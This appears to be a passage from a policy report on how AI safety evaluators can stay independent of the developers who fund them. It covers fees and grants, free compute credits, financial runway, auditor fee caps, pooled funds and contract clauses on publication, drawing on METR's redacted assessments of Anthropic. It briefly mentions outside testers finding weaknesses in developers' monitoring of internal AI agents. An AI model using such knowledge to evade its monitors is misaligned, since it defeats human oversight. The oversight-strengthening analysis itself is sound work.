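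If an offer passes, the organisation has to ask whether its safeguards would work under pressure. It can test them by writing down the most damaging finding it could plausibly make about the funder and working out what would happen next. Who would decide whether to publish, and does that person also need the developer to sign another contract? What could the developer withdraw immediately, and could the organisation manage without it? FAR.AI requires its leaders to approve every engagement, which should keep decisions consistent. But leaders are also responsible for the budget, so a board member with no part in fundraising might be a better judge of close cases.

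An organisation that doesn't trust its safeguards can often change the form of the support instead of refusing it. It can ask for a single payment rather than a yearly one, do the work without a fee, or suggest that the developer give through a fund the developer doesn't control.

### Whether a fee is safer than a gift

Apollo Research will take a fee but not a grant from a company it tests, while METR will take neither. Their policies reflect a disagreement about which kind of payment is more dangerous.

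One argument for charging fees is that free work makes a nonprofit's donors subsidise one of the richest industries in the world, since a developer that receives a free test or benchmark saves money it might otherwise have spent. Epoch AI and FAR.AI both give this as a reason for charging market prices. Apollo Research adds that it wants evaluation to become a functioning industry like larger, established ones, which would be difficult if evaluators worked for free.

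A fee also pays for a specific test, and the transaction ends when the evaluator delivers it. The contract makes both sides agree on the scope and dates before anyone knows the result. An organisation that receives a gift delivers nothing in return, and it may never learn what would make the developer decide against giving again.

The case against fees is that a client can take its business elsewhere. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. The agencies gave top ratings to securities built on risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed. *Key Institutional Considerations* argues that evaluators have the same incentive to be lenient when developers can shop around. Refusing pay that depends on the result doesn't remove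 this incentive. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor whose fee is guaranteed may still believe that the next contract depends on favourable findings.

The comparison with rating agencies is inexact because most outside testing is still voluntary for developers. A developer that dislikes an evaluator can stop outside testing, which gives it a great deal of power but may not push evaluators to compete on leniency as the agencies did. Laws that require audits will change this. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 will apply from January 2028 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies will no longer be able to skip an audit, so a dissatisfied one will have more reason to look for a more lenient auditor. It may also have more auditors to choose from, since Anthropic partnered with the consultancy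 Accenture in the autumn of 2026 to set up a full-service evaluation practice.

Koivula and Tlaie use another financial scandal to argue against direct payment. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. They take this as a warning about financial dependence in general. The case also supports Apollo Research's narrower rule, because the consulting fees came on top of the payment for the audit, much as a grant from a company would come on top of payment for evaluating it.

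Neither a fee nor a gift is safer in every case. Judging by the incentives, it makes sense to consider what the developer could withhold after an unwelcome finding. If it pays a grant in full at the start, it can withhold little except a future grant, but it has much more to withhold if it renews the grant every year. Similarly, a single test paid for in advance creates less pressure than a series of short contracts.

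The choice also depends on what work the organisation does. If it evaluates the funder, a fee for the evaluation is easier to defend than an unrestricted grant, which makes the organisation more dependent on the funder without giving the public an evaluation in return. If it never reports on the funder or its rivals, a grant may compromise it less than a commission, which would let the developer decide what the staff work on. Even then, the developer may have chosen the organisation for its existing views.

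Under a third arrangement, developers would pay for assessments without choosing the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company put about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. On the spending figures they used in 2025, each company would contribute between $10 million and $50 million, which they describe as similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations* goes further and calls for legislation to make the payments compulsory. A developer could object that an assigned evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but could not choose its own.

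Both voluntary and mixed funding have precedents. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, and separate committees, independent of both funders, oversee and review its research. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, but the money was meant to last six years and the board depends on Meta to add more. A voluntary fund for AI evaluation would have the same weakness. Brundage and colleagues urged progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but they found little evidence about which would work and did not endorse one. A safety organisation deciding on an offer this year will usually have to choose between charging a fee, accepting a gift and taking no money.

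### Free tokens and other support in kind

METR refuses developers' cash but uses their free tokens. Offers of free tokens are common. *The Launch of AVERI* introduces a think tank that Brundage co-founded to promote the auditing of frontier AI. Brundage lists no developer among its funders, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had all offered it credits.

Unlike cash, tokens can't be spent on salaries or rent, and they work only on the developer's own models. An evaluator that uses $200,000 worth of tokens to test a model has no more money afterwards than before. The developer has made it cheaper to scrutinise its own product, which is hard to object to.

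The difference between tokens and cash shrinks when staff use the tokens for other things. If an organisation has set aside $500,000 for models that help its staff write code and analyse data, and a developer supplies that use free, the organisation can spend that money on researchers, just as it could with a cash grant. METR uses its tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, so some of them may free up money in this way.

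Credits are worse than cash in one respect, because a developer would find it much easier to switch them off halfway through a project than to recover a grant that is already in the bank. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controls the resources behind twelve African evaluation projects. Under its definition, evaluators control a resource only if the provider cannot withdraw it at will, so they control philanthropic grants but only partly control credits from a provider. None of the teams that designed their own evaluations but relied on infrastructure controlled by others achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from how the researchers define independence, and they did not test whether credits change findings.

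An organisation that buys its tokens avoids the gift but still partly depends on the developer. The developer can close a paying customer's account, and it doesn't sell ordinary customers access to unreleased models. A reasonable compromise is to accept free tokens for testing the developer's own models and to pay for everything else. An organisation that can't afford this should at least know what its free tokens would cost, so that it can plan for losing them. Transluce has a slightly looser rule. It may accept credits that lower the cost of evaluating a developer's system or of related research, and it discloses them in the publications that used them.

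### The objection that evaluation serves the companies

Some critics object to any working relationship between an evaluator and a developer, paid or unpaid, because they think it helps the developer look responsible. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, gives this view some support by listing building confidence in safety claims among the benefits of outside assessment. A developer can mention a respected evaluator in a launch announcement even if the evaluator's findings changed nothing.

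The strongest critics, some of whom want governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI, also argue that a company should have to show that its model is safe. Testing models one at a time, they say, seems to assume that the company may go ahead unless someone else shows that the model is dangerous. They add that evaluation takes talented people and donations that could support a campaign for binding laws.

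Evaluators can reply that nobody can learn much about the most serious risks from outside. METR's staff could find weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents because both companies gave them access, and METR published reports on both exercises. Evaluators can also point out that Illinois could hardly require outside audits of frontier developers if no one outside those companies knew how to do one.

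Much of the dispute depends on whether a bad result has consequences. If a developer can ignore an evaluator's warning and still advertise the evaluator's involvement, the critics are right that the developer gains more than the public does. But if a regulator, an insurer or the company's own rules would delay a release because of the warning, the evaluator's knowledge justifies a good deal of awkwardness. Before agreeing to a test, an organisation can ask who will receive the report and what they have committed to do if the result is bad.

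However, the reply about access does not justify taking money. METR gets access without charging, so an evaluator that charges needs another reason, such as the cost of its staff or its donors' unwillingness to subsidise developers. Refusing payment doesn't answer the objection either, because an unpaid test looks more independent and so gives a developer at least as much credibility as a paid one. The same critics also complain that evaluators use charitable money to do companies' testing for them. A market fee would meet that complaint but make the evaluator less independent.

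The organisation can, however, limit how much credibility it lends. Some people understood METR to be claiming that it had audited something or was providing meaningful oversight, and METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim either. A developer can't honestly present a limited test as an audit once the tester has publicly said it wasn't one. Transluce requires developers to disclose that they paid for an evaluation, including when they use it to satisfy a regulator. Both measures work better if the organisation and the developer agree on the wording before the work begins.

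### Three invented offers

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator has revenue of $8 million a year, none of it from developers, their employees or linked foundations. It tests models for dangerous abilities and publishes a yearly comparison of developers' safeguards. In one month, a large developer makes it three separate offers: an unrestricted grant, a paid test of an unreleased model and a commission to build a benchmark. The table gives the most likely answer to each offer under each published policy. Some entries are inferences, because few of the policies were written to cover all three cases.

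| Organisation | Unrestricted grant | Paid pre-release test | Commissioned benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| METR | Refuse | Test without a fee | Refuse the fee |
| Apollo Research | Refuse if it evaluates the developer | Accept at a fair market rate | Accept at a fair market rate |
| FAR.AI | Accept within the 10% cap | Accept within the cap | Accept within the cap, keeping the right to publish |
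| Transluce | Accept and disclose | Accept if both sides disclose the payment | Accept without editorial control for the developer |
| Epoch AI | Unclear | Accept after its six questions | Accept after its six questions |

The grant is a gift of $2 million a year for three years, and would make up a fifth of the evaluator's revenue. The developer will confirm each year's payment in January, so it can stop the money after any report it dislikes. The evaluator reports on this developer and its rivals every year, so the conflict of interest is about as direct as it could be. Apollo Research's rule against grants from companies under evaluation would prohibit this one.

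Without such a rule, the evaluator might ask for all $6 million at the start. This would reduce the developer's influence over the evaluator, but readers of the yearly comparison would still have good reason to wonder whether the money had affected the developer's grade. The evaluator should decline the money and could suggest a pooled fund instead. A nonprofit whose only work was training researchers could reasonably accept a smaller, single payment and disclose it.

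For the test, the developer offers $400,000 for four weeks' work on an unreleased model, with free tokens and a public summary. The evaluator will comment directly on the developer's product, but the public will get information it could not get otherwise. The fee is under 5% of the evaluator's revenue, and the tokens are for testing the developer's own model.

Under the draft contract, though, the developer will pay half the fee at the start and half when it "accepts" the report. If it disliked the findings, it could keep asking for changes and withhold the remaining $200,000, so part of the fee would in effect depend on the result. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests tying payments to milestones such as finishing data collection and delivering the final assessment. With that change and satisfactory publication terms, the evaluator should accept the money and disclose that the developer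 paid for the test. If the developer won't make the change, the evaluator can decline, or offer to do the test without a fee if its donors will cover the cost.

The benchmark is the hardest to judge. The developer offers $1 million for 300 difficult problems in finding software flaws. It would own the problems and see every answer, and the evaluator would publish the scores of all the leading models. The fee is for defined work and has no conditions on the result, but the evaluator would be ranking the developer's models against those of rivals that had never seen the problems. The evaluator would have to keep the right to publish scores for any model, withhold some of the problems from the developer, and tell the people who write the problems who is paying.

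Epoch AI's experience suggests that a benchmark commissioned by one funder can later attract others. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, but Coefficient Giving later paid for improvements to it, and in 2026 Google DeepMind had Epoch AI use it to evaluate DeepMind's mathematics system. The hypothetical evaluator could also look for a second funder, so that no developer would have paid for the whole benchmark.

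The organisation also has to consider its mission. Epoch AI openly accepts that some of its projects may advance AI, because its purpose is to inform the public and it takes no position on whether AI progress is good. But an evaluator that warns about AI-assisted hacking could undermine its mission by selling a developer several hundred hard problems in finding software flaws, with answers, because these could help the developer train the ability the evaluator warns about. If the developer will not agree in writing to use the problems only for testing, the evaluator should turn the commission down, even if every other term is sound.

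## Keeping enough runway to refuse or lose the developer's money

An evaluator can turn down a bad contract only if it can pay its staff without that income. After signing, it must also be able to survive losing the developer's money. If an unwelcome report would force it to close within a few months, its managers will know that while they write the report, so the developer can influence them without making a threat. An organisation can work out how exposed it is from a few figures in its accounts. Reducing the exposure takes longer, and is much easier before the developer's money becomes part of the budget.

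### Measuring dependence

Runway is the time an organisation can operate before its reserves run out:

runway in years = reserves ÷ (yearly costs − remaining yearly income)

A hypothetical nonprofit spends $6.0 million a year and has $4.5 million in reserves. Each year, foundations give it $3.0 million, one developer pays it $2.4 million, and that developer's employees donate $0.6 million. Its income matches its costs, so it doesn't draw on its reserves while all these funders keep paying.

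If the developer leaves, the nonprofit has $3.6 million of income and a yearly shortfall of $2.4 million, so its $4.5 million in reserves lasts 22.5 months. The developer's employees might stop giving too, out of loyalty or because a fall in the company's value has made them poorer. The shortfall would then be $3.0 million a year, and its reserves would last 18 months.

The developer share, the fraction of yearly revenue that comes from developers, also depends on whether the nonprofit counts gifts from those employees. The share is 40% if it counts only the company's payments and 50% if it includes the gifts.

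An organisation can get a small share of its income from a developer and still have a short runway. Another organisation with the same costs might get only 15% of its income, or $0.9 million, from a developer but have just $225,000 in the bank. If it lost the developer's money, its savings would cover the gap for three months. Managers need both figures to know how much income they could lose and how long they would have to respond.

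| What happens to the invented nonprofit | Yearly costs | Remaining income | Shortfall | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer leaves | $6.0m | $3.6m | $2.4m | 22.5 months |
| Developer and its employees leave | $6.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m | 18 months |
| Developer leaves, and free tokens worth $0.4m need replacing | $6.4m | $3.6m | $2.8m | 19 months |
| Developer leaves, and costs fall 10% at once | $5.4m | $3.6m | $1.8m | 30 months |
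| Nonprofit adopts a 10% cap on the developer's money | $6.0m | $4.0m | $2.0m | 27 months |

In the last row, the developer's payment is 10% of the nonprofit's new total income, which is below $6.0 million because the developer pays less. With $3.6 million from other sources, that payment is 0.1 × 3.6 ÷ 0.9 = $0.4 million. A cap like FAR.AI's would therefore cost this nonprofit $2.0 million a year and leave it with only four and a half months more runway than losing the developer altogether.

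A cap works much better for an organisation that has never grown beyond it. If the nonprofit had kept its costs to $4.0 million, it would face a shortfall of $0.4 million when the developer left, and the same reserves would last more than eleven years. To keep the developer's full $2.4 million within a 10% cap, it would have to raise $21.6 million a year from other funders.

The simple formula can also overstate an organisation's runway. Some reserves may be unavailable, because a donor has restricted them to one project or because the organisation must keep money for notice pay. If $1.5 million of the nonprofit's reserves is unavailable, its runway without the developer drops from 22.5 months to 15. Reserves can also lose value. A slump in the AI industry could reduce the value of AI stocks, such as those Epoch AI holds, just as developers were cutting their budgets. If a third of the nonprofit's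 reserves were in AI stocks that halved in value, its runway would drop from 22.5 months to under 19.

### The limits that auditors use

Financial auditors have long had to decide how much income from one client is too much. *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), from IESBA, the international board that sets ethical standards for accountants, has stricter rules for clients of public interest, such as listed companies. If one of these clients provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before issuing its opinion. After five such years, the firm must stop auditing that client. For other clients, the firm must consider an outside review after five years above 30%.

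British limits are tighter. According to ICAEW, an institute of chartered accountants, fees from a listed or public-interest client should not regularly exceed 10% of the firm's income, or 15% for any other client. Extra precautions start at 5% and 10% respectively. The British standard does not define "regularly", but ICAEW suggests treating three years as regular.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors avoid depending materially on any one client, but they doubt that 10% or 15% of income is the right limit. Auditors have so few possible clients that they may be unable to stay below either figure and may need a higher threshold. An evaluator funded entirely by fees would need at least ten clients paying equal amounts to keep each within 10%, and at least seven to keep each below 15%. The Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine developers, and if all nine paid such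 an evaluator equally, it would still get 11% of its income from each.

Thorough audits make the limits harder to meet. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest of their four levels of assurance might cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit at the next level, which gives the auditor more access and relies less on the company's own statements, might cost $1 million or more. A $1 million audit would be 17% of the invented nonprofit's revenue. An organisation would need revenue of at least $10 million to keep it within 10%.

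A strict percentage limit would therefore favour large firms with other lines of business. Accenture, which is setting up an evaluation practice with Anthropic, could take on the most expensive audit without the fee coming near 10% of its revenue. But a firm of that size may also hope to sell a developer consulting or other services. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between auditing and such work, which a limit on fees can't replace.

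The auditors' limits also apply to each client separately. An evaluator with nine developers as clients could stay within a limit of 15% per client while getting all its income from the industry. No single developer could force it to close by withdrawing its money, but the developers might share an interest in lenient testing or in leaving some subject unstudied. A safety organisation should calculate the share of its income from the developer that pays it most and the share from all developers together.

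A safety organisation also has to decide which payers to count as one. In 2024, British regulators restricted the fees an audit firm could earn from separate entities under one controlling party. Linklaters' *What do the FRC’s revised Ethical Standard and new ORITP Guidance mean* reports that smaller audit firms feared losing substantial income as a result. A safety organisation could lose income in the same way if it counted a developer and its affiliated foundation as one payer, but counting them separately would understate how much money one group of people could withdraw.

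The IESBA code's staged response may suit AI evaluation better than its percentages do. An evaluator that got more than 15% of its income from one developer for a second year could ask another evaluator to review its work before publication. The code also accepts a joint audit in place of an outside review if only one firm is over the limit and each does enough work to take full responsibility for the opinion. In a small field, though, the reviewer may depend on the same developer.

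Both sets of rules contain exceptions that an AI evaluator might need. Britain lets a new audit firm exceed the 15% limit for up to two years if its client is neither listed nor of public interest and an outsider reviews the work. IESBA lets a firm continue beyond the fifth year if, for example, no viable alternative exists, but the firm must first consult a regulator or professional body, which must agree that continuing is in the public interest. AI evaluation has no established body of this kind, so an evaluator making the same argument would mostly be deciding for itself whether it should continue.

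### Making the money last longer

An organisation can lengthen its runway by building reserves, arranging for grants to end at different times, collecting payment early and keeping its permanent costs low.

Managers can set a target for reserves by estimating how long it would take to replace the lost income or shrink in an orderly way. If the invented nonprofit thinks it would need two years to replace the income from both the developer and the employees, it needs $6.0 million in reserves, $1.5 million more than it has. It could work towards that target by saving part of every payment from the developer. If it saves $0.8 million of the developer's $2.4 million and cuts its costs to $5.2 million, it will have $5.3 million in reserves after a year. Losing the developer would then leave a shortfall of $1.6 million a year, so its runway would be almost 40 months, up from 22.5.

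While the nonprofit is saving, it does less research, and foundations may prefer to support a group with less in the bank. A reserve also helps only if managers are willing to spend it. If they would start dismissing people as soon as the developer leaves, a long runway will not make them much more willing to risk losing the developer's money.

The runway formula treats the remaining income as permanent, but most grants end. Suppose the developer leaves when the foundations' grants have one year to run. If all $3.0 million lapses at the end of that year, the nonprofit lasts about 17 months in total. If it has instead arranged three grants of $1.0 million that end in different years, and only one lapses, it lasts about 19 months. The gain is modest because the nonprofit has by then spent more than half its reserves covering the loss of the developer's money. Staggering the grants is more useful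 before the developer leaves, when the nonprofit is deciding whether to publish something unwelcome, because it rarely has to renew all its grants in the same year.

Replacing the developer with a single foundation would leave the nonprofit just as dependent on one funder, and it would also have to consider how others see that foundation. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can and has many donors interested in AI risk. An evaluator could refuse every payment from developers and still face this complaint. Funding from several foundations with different views would protect it better than funding from one, although few foundations fund this work.

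The nonprofit is also safer if the developer pays in advance. With the whole year's money paid in January, it can publish in March without depending on later payments. The contract has to prevent the developer from reclaiming the money over findings it dislikes. If the developer instead pays every quarter in arrears and withholds the last instalment, the nonprofit loses $0.6 million it has already spent, and with it three months of runway. IESBA expects audit firms to collect overdue fees before they issue their reports, since an unpaid bill gives the auditor another reason to please the client.

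Lowering permanent costs has the largest effect. If half of the work paid for by the developer ended automatically with the contract, the nonprofit would have to cover only $1.2 million a year, and its reserves would last 45 months. It could do this by spending the developer's money on computing, outside specialists and short projects. Putting its own researchers on contracts that end with the developer's payments would also lower permanent costs, but the people writing the findings could then lose their jobs if the developer stopped paying. It makes more sense to fund their posts from the most secure income.

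But a small staff limits what an evaluator can do. METR has described hiring as the main constraint on its research and said that high pay at AI companies made it harder. An evaluator that keeps its costs down may lose its best people to the companies it tests, or lack the staff for an audit lasting several months. A $1 million fee is also a larger share of a smaller budget, so a leaner organisation can have a longer runway and still get a larger share of its funding from developers.

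### An experiment with polluting factories

These measures help an organisation cope when a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator. Other proposals would have someone else choose the evaluator instead. The best evidence for them comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to change how auditors were chosen and paid.

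Factories with high pollution potential already had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could work for the same factory for only three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories could buy a report for less than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that some auditors did not take them.

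The sample contained 473 plants. The researchers assigned about half at random to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
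- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched these checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings were within the legal limit, while independent checks found that about 56% were. The new system cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new one. The improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones, since the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed.

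Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. But some false reporting continued. For one air pollutant, 39% of the auditors' readings under the new system were just below the legal limit, compared with 14% of the independent checks at the same group of plants.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment could not measure how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because a higher fee alone would leave plants free to bribe their auditors, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of honest work. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own in the second year. The study is not proof that a pooled fund works without the other three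 parts.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that assessors move on from a company after a set period, as some auditors must. Gujarat's old system had such a rule, but its auditors still filed false reports, presumably because their next client would also want a lenient report.

AI evaluation differs from the Gujarat audits in ways that could weaken the result. An inspector can remeasure a chimney's smoke a week later and compare the number with the auditor's, but competent evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users. A second team could still repeat part of an evaluation if it had the same version of the model, the same access and a budget for the tests. Paying evaluators for agreeing with the second team would also be risky, since both might learn to give the conventional answer.

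Gujarat's regulator could also fine or close a polluting plant, whereas an AI developer may face no penalty after a bad evaluation. Finally, the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether an industry would keep paying auditors it could not choose.

### Industry funds and a clearinghouse

AI developers already back one small pooled fund, which supports FAR.AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the funders. The fund began in late 2023 with just over $10 million. It chose its second round of grants from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

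A pooled fund can greatly reduce the damage any one company can do by withdrawing its money. Suppose the invented nonprofit's $2.4 million came from a fund with four equal contributors. If one of them left and the fund cut all its grants in proportion, the nonprofit would lose $0.6 million a year and could cover the loss for seven and a half years. If the whole fund closed, it would be back to 22.5 months. Developers face many of the same market conditions and political disputes, so they may well cut their contributions at the same time.

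The AI Safety Fund is also small. Its original $10 million would fund one organisation like the invented nonprofit for 20 months. The forum plans to spend what remains on narrowly defined projects, which does little to help an evaluator pay permanent staff.

The fund's independence depended on its administrator, the Meridian Institute, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The developers' own forum now manages the fund directly. A month after the announcement, Koivula and Tlaie cited Meridian's original role as a precedent for the much larger fund they proposed, which any company could refuse to join. They want an independent nonprofit to run it, partly because competition law may restrict what rival companies can do together. They suggest linking contributions to AI spending, which would let the proposed fund grow with the industry but would also reduce its income when investment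 fell.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes removing that choice by law. It cites the fees American drug companies have paid since 1992 to fund the regulator's review of their products, and the fees public companies must pay to fund the PCAOB, which oversees their auditors. Under its plan, a fund administrator would collect the money, choose evaluators from competing bids and pay them. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The reserve could pay for checks like those in Gujarat.

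This plan removes the developer's control over the contract but gives the administrator a great deal of power. Evaluators that now worry about pleasing a developer might instead worry about pleasing the committee that assigns the work. The proposal includes fixed terms, published rules and recusal for committee members, along with rotation among qualified evaluators. It also acknowledges that many of the institutions it relies on do not yet exist, so a safety organisation can't include them in next year's budget.

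The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a system between a voluntary fund and a compulsory one. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign them to audits, and companies that opted in would pay fees to help support it. Participating developers could not choose a lenient auditor. However, the developers with the most to hide could stay out, and a dissatisfied company might be able to leave unless it had committed for several years.

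The federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, less expert and more exposed to partisan influence. It therefore prefers that private auditors do the testing under government supervision. But the clearinghouse would still choose among those auditors, so a government could try to influence the assignments to protect a favoured company or punish another.

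Insurers could also pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues see them as natural customers for accurate audits, because a company that insures a developer against claims loses money if it underestimates the risk. This depends on insurers offering the cover, and Koivula and Tlaie doubt that they can price AI risks easily, because one failure could cause losses around the world at once. An insurer also has little financial reason to investigate harms that its policy excludes or losses above its payout limit.

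### Government money

Governments can fund evaluation without asking developers for anything. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), favoured more federal support for independent auditing after respondents to the agency's consultation warned that companies could capture the auditors they hired. Governments can also employ evaluators themselves. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's budget at £66 million a year, with more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart had far less.

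Government funding does not guarantee that findings will be published. Brundage and colleagues describe reporting on government assessments as uncommon and limited, though the British institute publishes more than most. In *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, Hale (2026) reports that American agencies have been sued, and have also been criticised for revealing few details about how they test frontier models. An evaluator paid by a secretive agency could be free of developers' influence and still be unable to publish its results.

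The available grants may also be unsuitable. AI Forge, an American research programme planned for the summer of 2026, expected to award about $750,000 to $3 million to projects lasting up to a year. According to Granted AI, a site that covers research funding, only universities could apply. Even if independent nonprofits had been eligible, a one-year grant would have done little to lengthen their runway unless they could save part of the money.

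Some government programmes also include developers' money. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project supports research on making AI systems behave as intended. Its first round funded projects in eight countries (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). OpenAI committed about £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed. Because a government institute stands between these companies and the researchers, it is harder for a company to punish one project. The companies could still decline to support another round, so a recipient should allow for that when calculating its runway.

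## Negotiating publication, confidentiality and access

An evaluator with ample financial reserves can take longer to negotiate a contract, but the contract still determines what its readers will learn. Evaluators that charge nothing also need written terms, because a developer will not let outsiders into its offices or give them an unreleased model to test without some promise of confidentiality. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, yet Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this because its agreement gave it that right.

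### What Anthropic removed

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that METR placed the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

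METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not the majority of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

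These gaps are more serious because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation. The figures that remain public span a wide range. Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

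The public would have known even less without METR's access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

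METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published the same day under the same redaction terms. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. So Anthropic did not use its redaction right to remove everything unflattering, although outsiders can't check what the missing passages contained.

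### Seven clauses

The table gives a strong and a weak wording for each of seven clauses. The wordings are illustrative, and an organisation would need a lawyer to adapt them.

| Clause | Wording that protects the evaluator | Wording that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial control | The evaluator alone decides what the report says and when it appears. The developer may suggest corrections. | The parties will agree the text of any publication. |
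| Redaction | Within 15 working days, the developer may remove information in the listed categories, giving a reason each time. Each redaction lapses after 12 months unless the developer justifies renewing it. | The developer may remove any information it considers confidential. |
| Disclosure of redactions | The evaluator may disclose these terms, describe what the developer removed and explain how far its conclusions depend on it. | The existence and terms of this agreement are confidential. |
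| Ownership | The evaluator owns its report, methods and test materials. The developer owns its models and data. | All work product belongs to the developer. |
| Public models | Nothing here limits the evaluator's freedom to test publicly available models or comment on them from public information. | The evaluator will not comment on the developer's products without consent. |
| Payment | Fees, credits and access do not depend on the findings. | Fees are due once the developer is satisfied with the report. |
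| Termination | If either party ends the work early, the evaluator may publish its findings so far and say who ended it. | On termination, the evaluator will return all materials and publish nothing further. |

### Control of the text

METR and Anthropic used several arrangements in the same autumn. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR assessed how well the model could do AI research. According to METR (2026), it drafted a summary under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. That version appeared in the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. In November, METR published a summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 with the same note on independence (METR, 2026). The summary's observations dated from 23 September, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic still insists on editing new work.

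A right to edit is harder for readers to assess than a right to redact, because an edit leaves no visible gap. An evaluator might write that a model can probably do a dangerous task, and the developer might change this to say that the tests were inconclusive. Both sentences could be defensible, and nobody outside would know about the first. Anthropic needed METR's sign-off to publish the text, but METR would presumably have lost its place in the system card by refusing. There is no public evidence that Anthropic made important changes, but a reader of the summary cannot check whether it did.

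An evaluator can solve this by publishing its draft beside the final version. METR did something similar in May 2026, when it published two versions of its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). One was the original review, and the other was updated to anticipate changes to Anthropic's report. An appendix explained the differences between the two versions, and METR recommended that readers use the original.

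Anthropic had still more power over a review that METR published in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto publication and redact any part of their text. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its feedback but did not change their conclusions, and they expected different terms in future.

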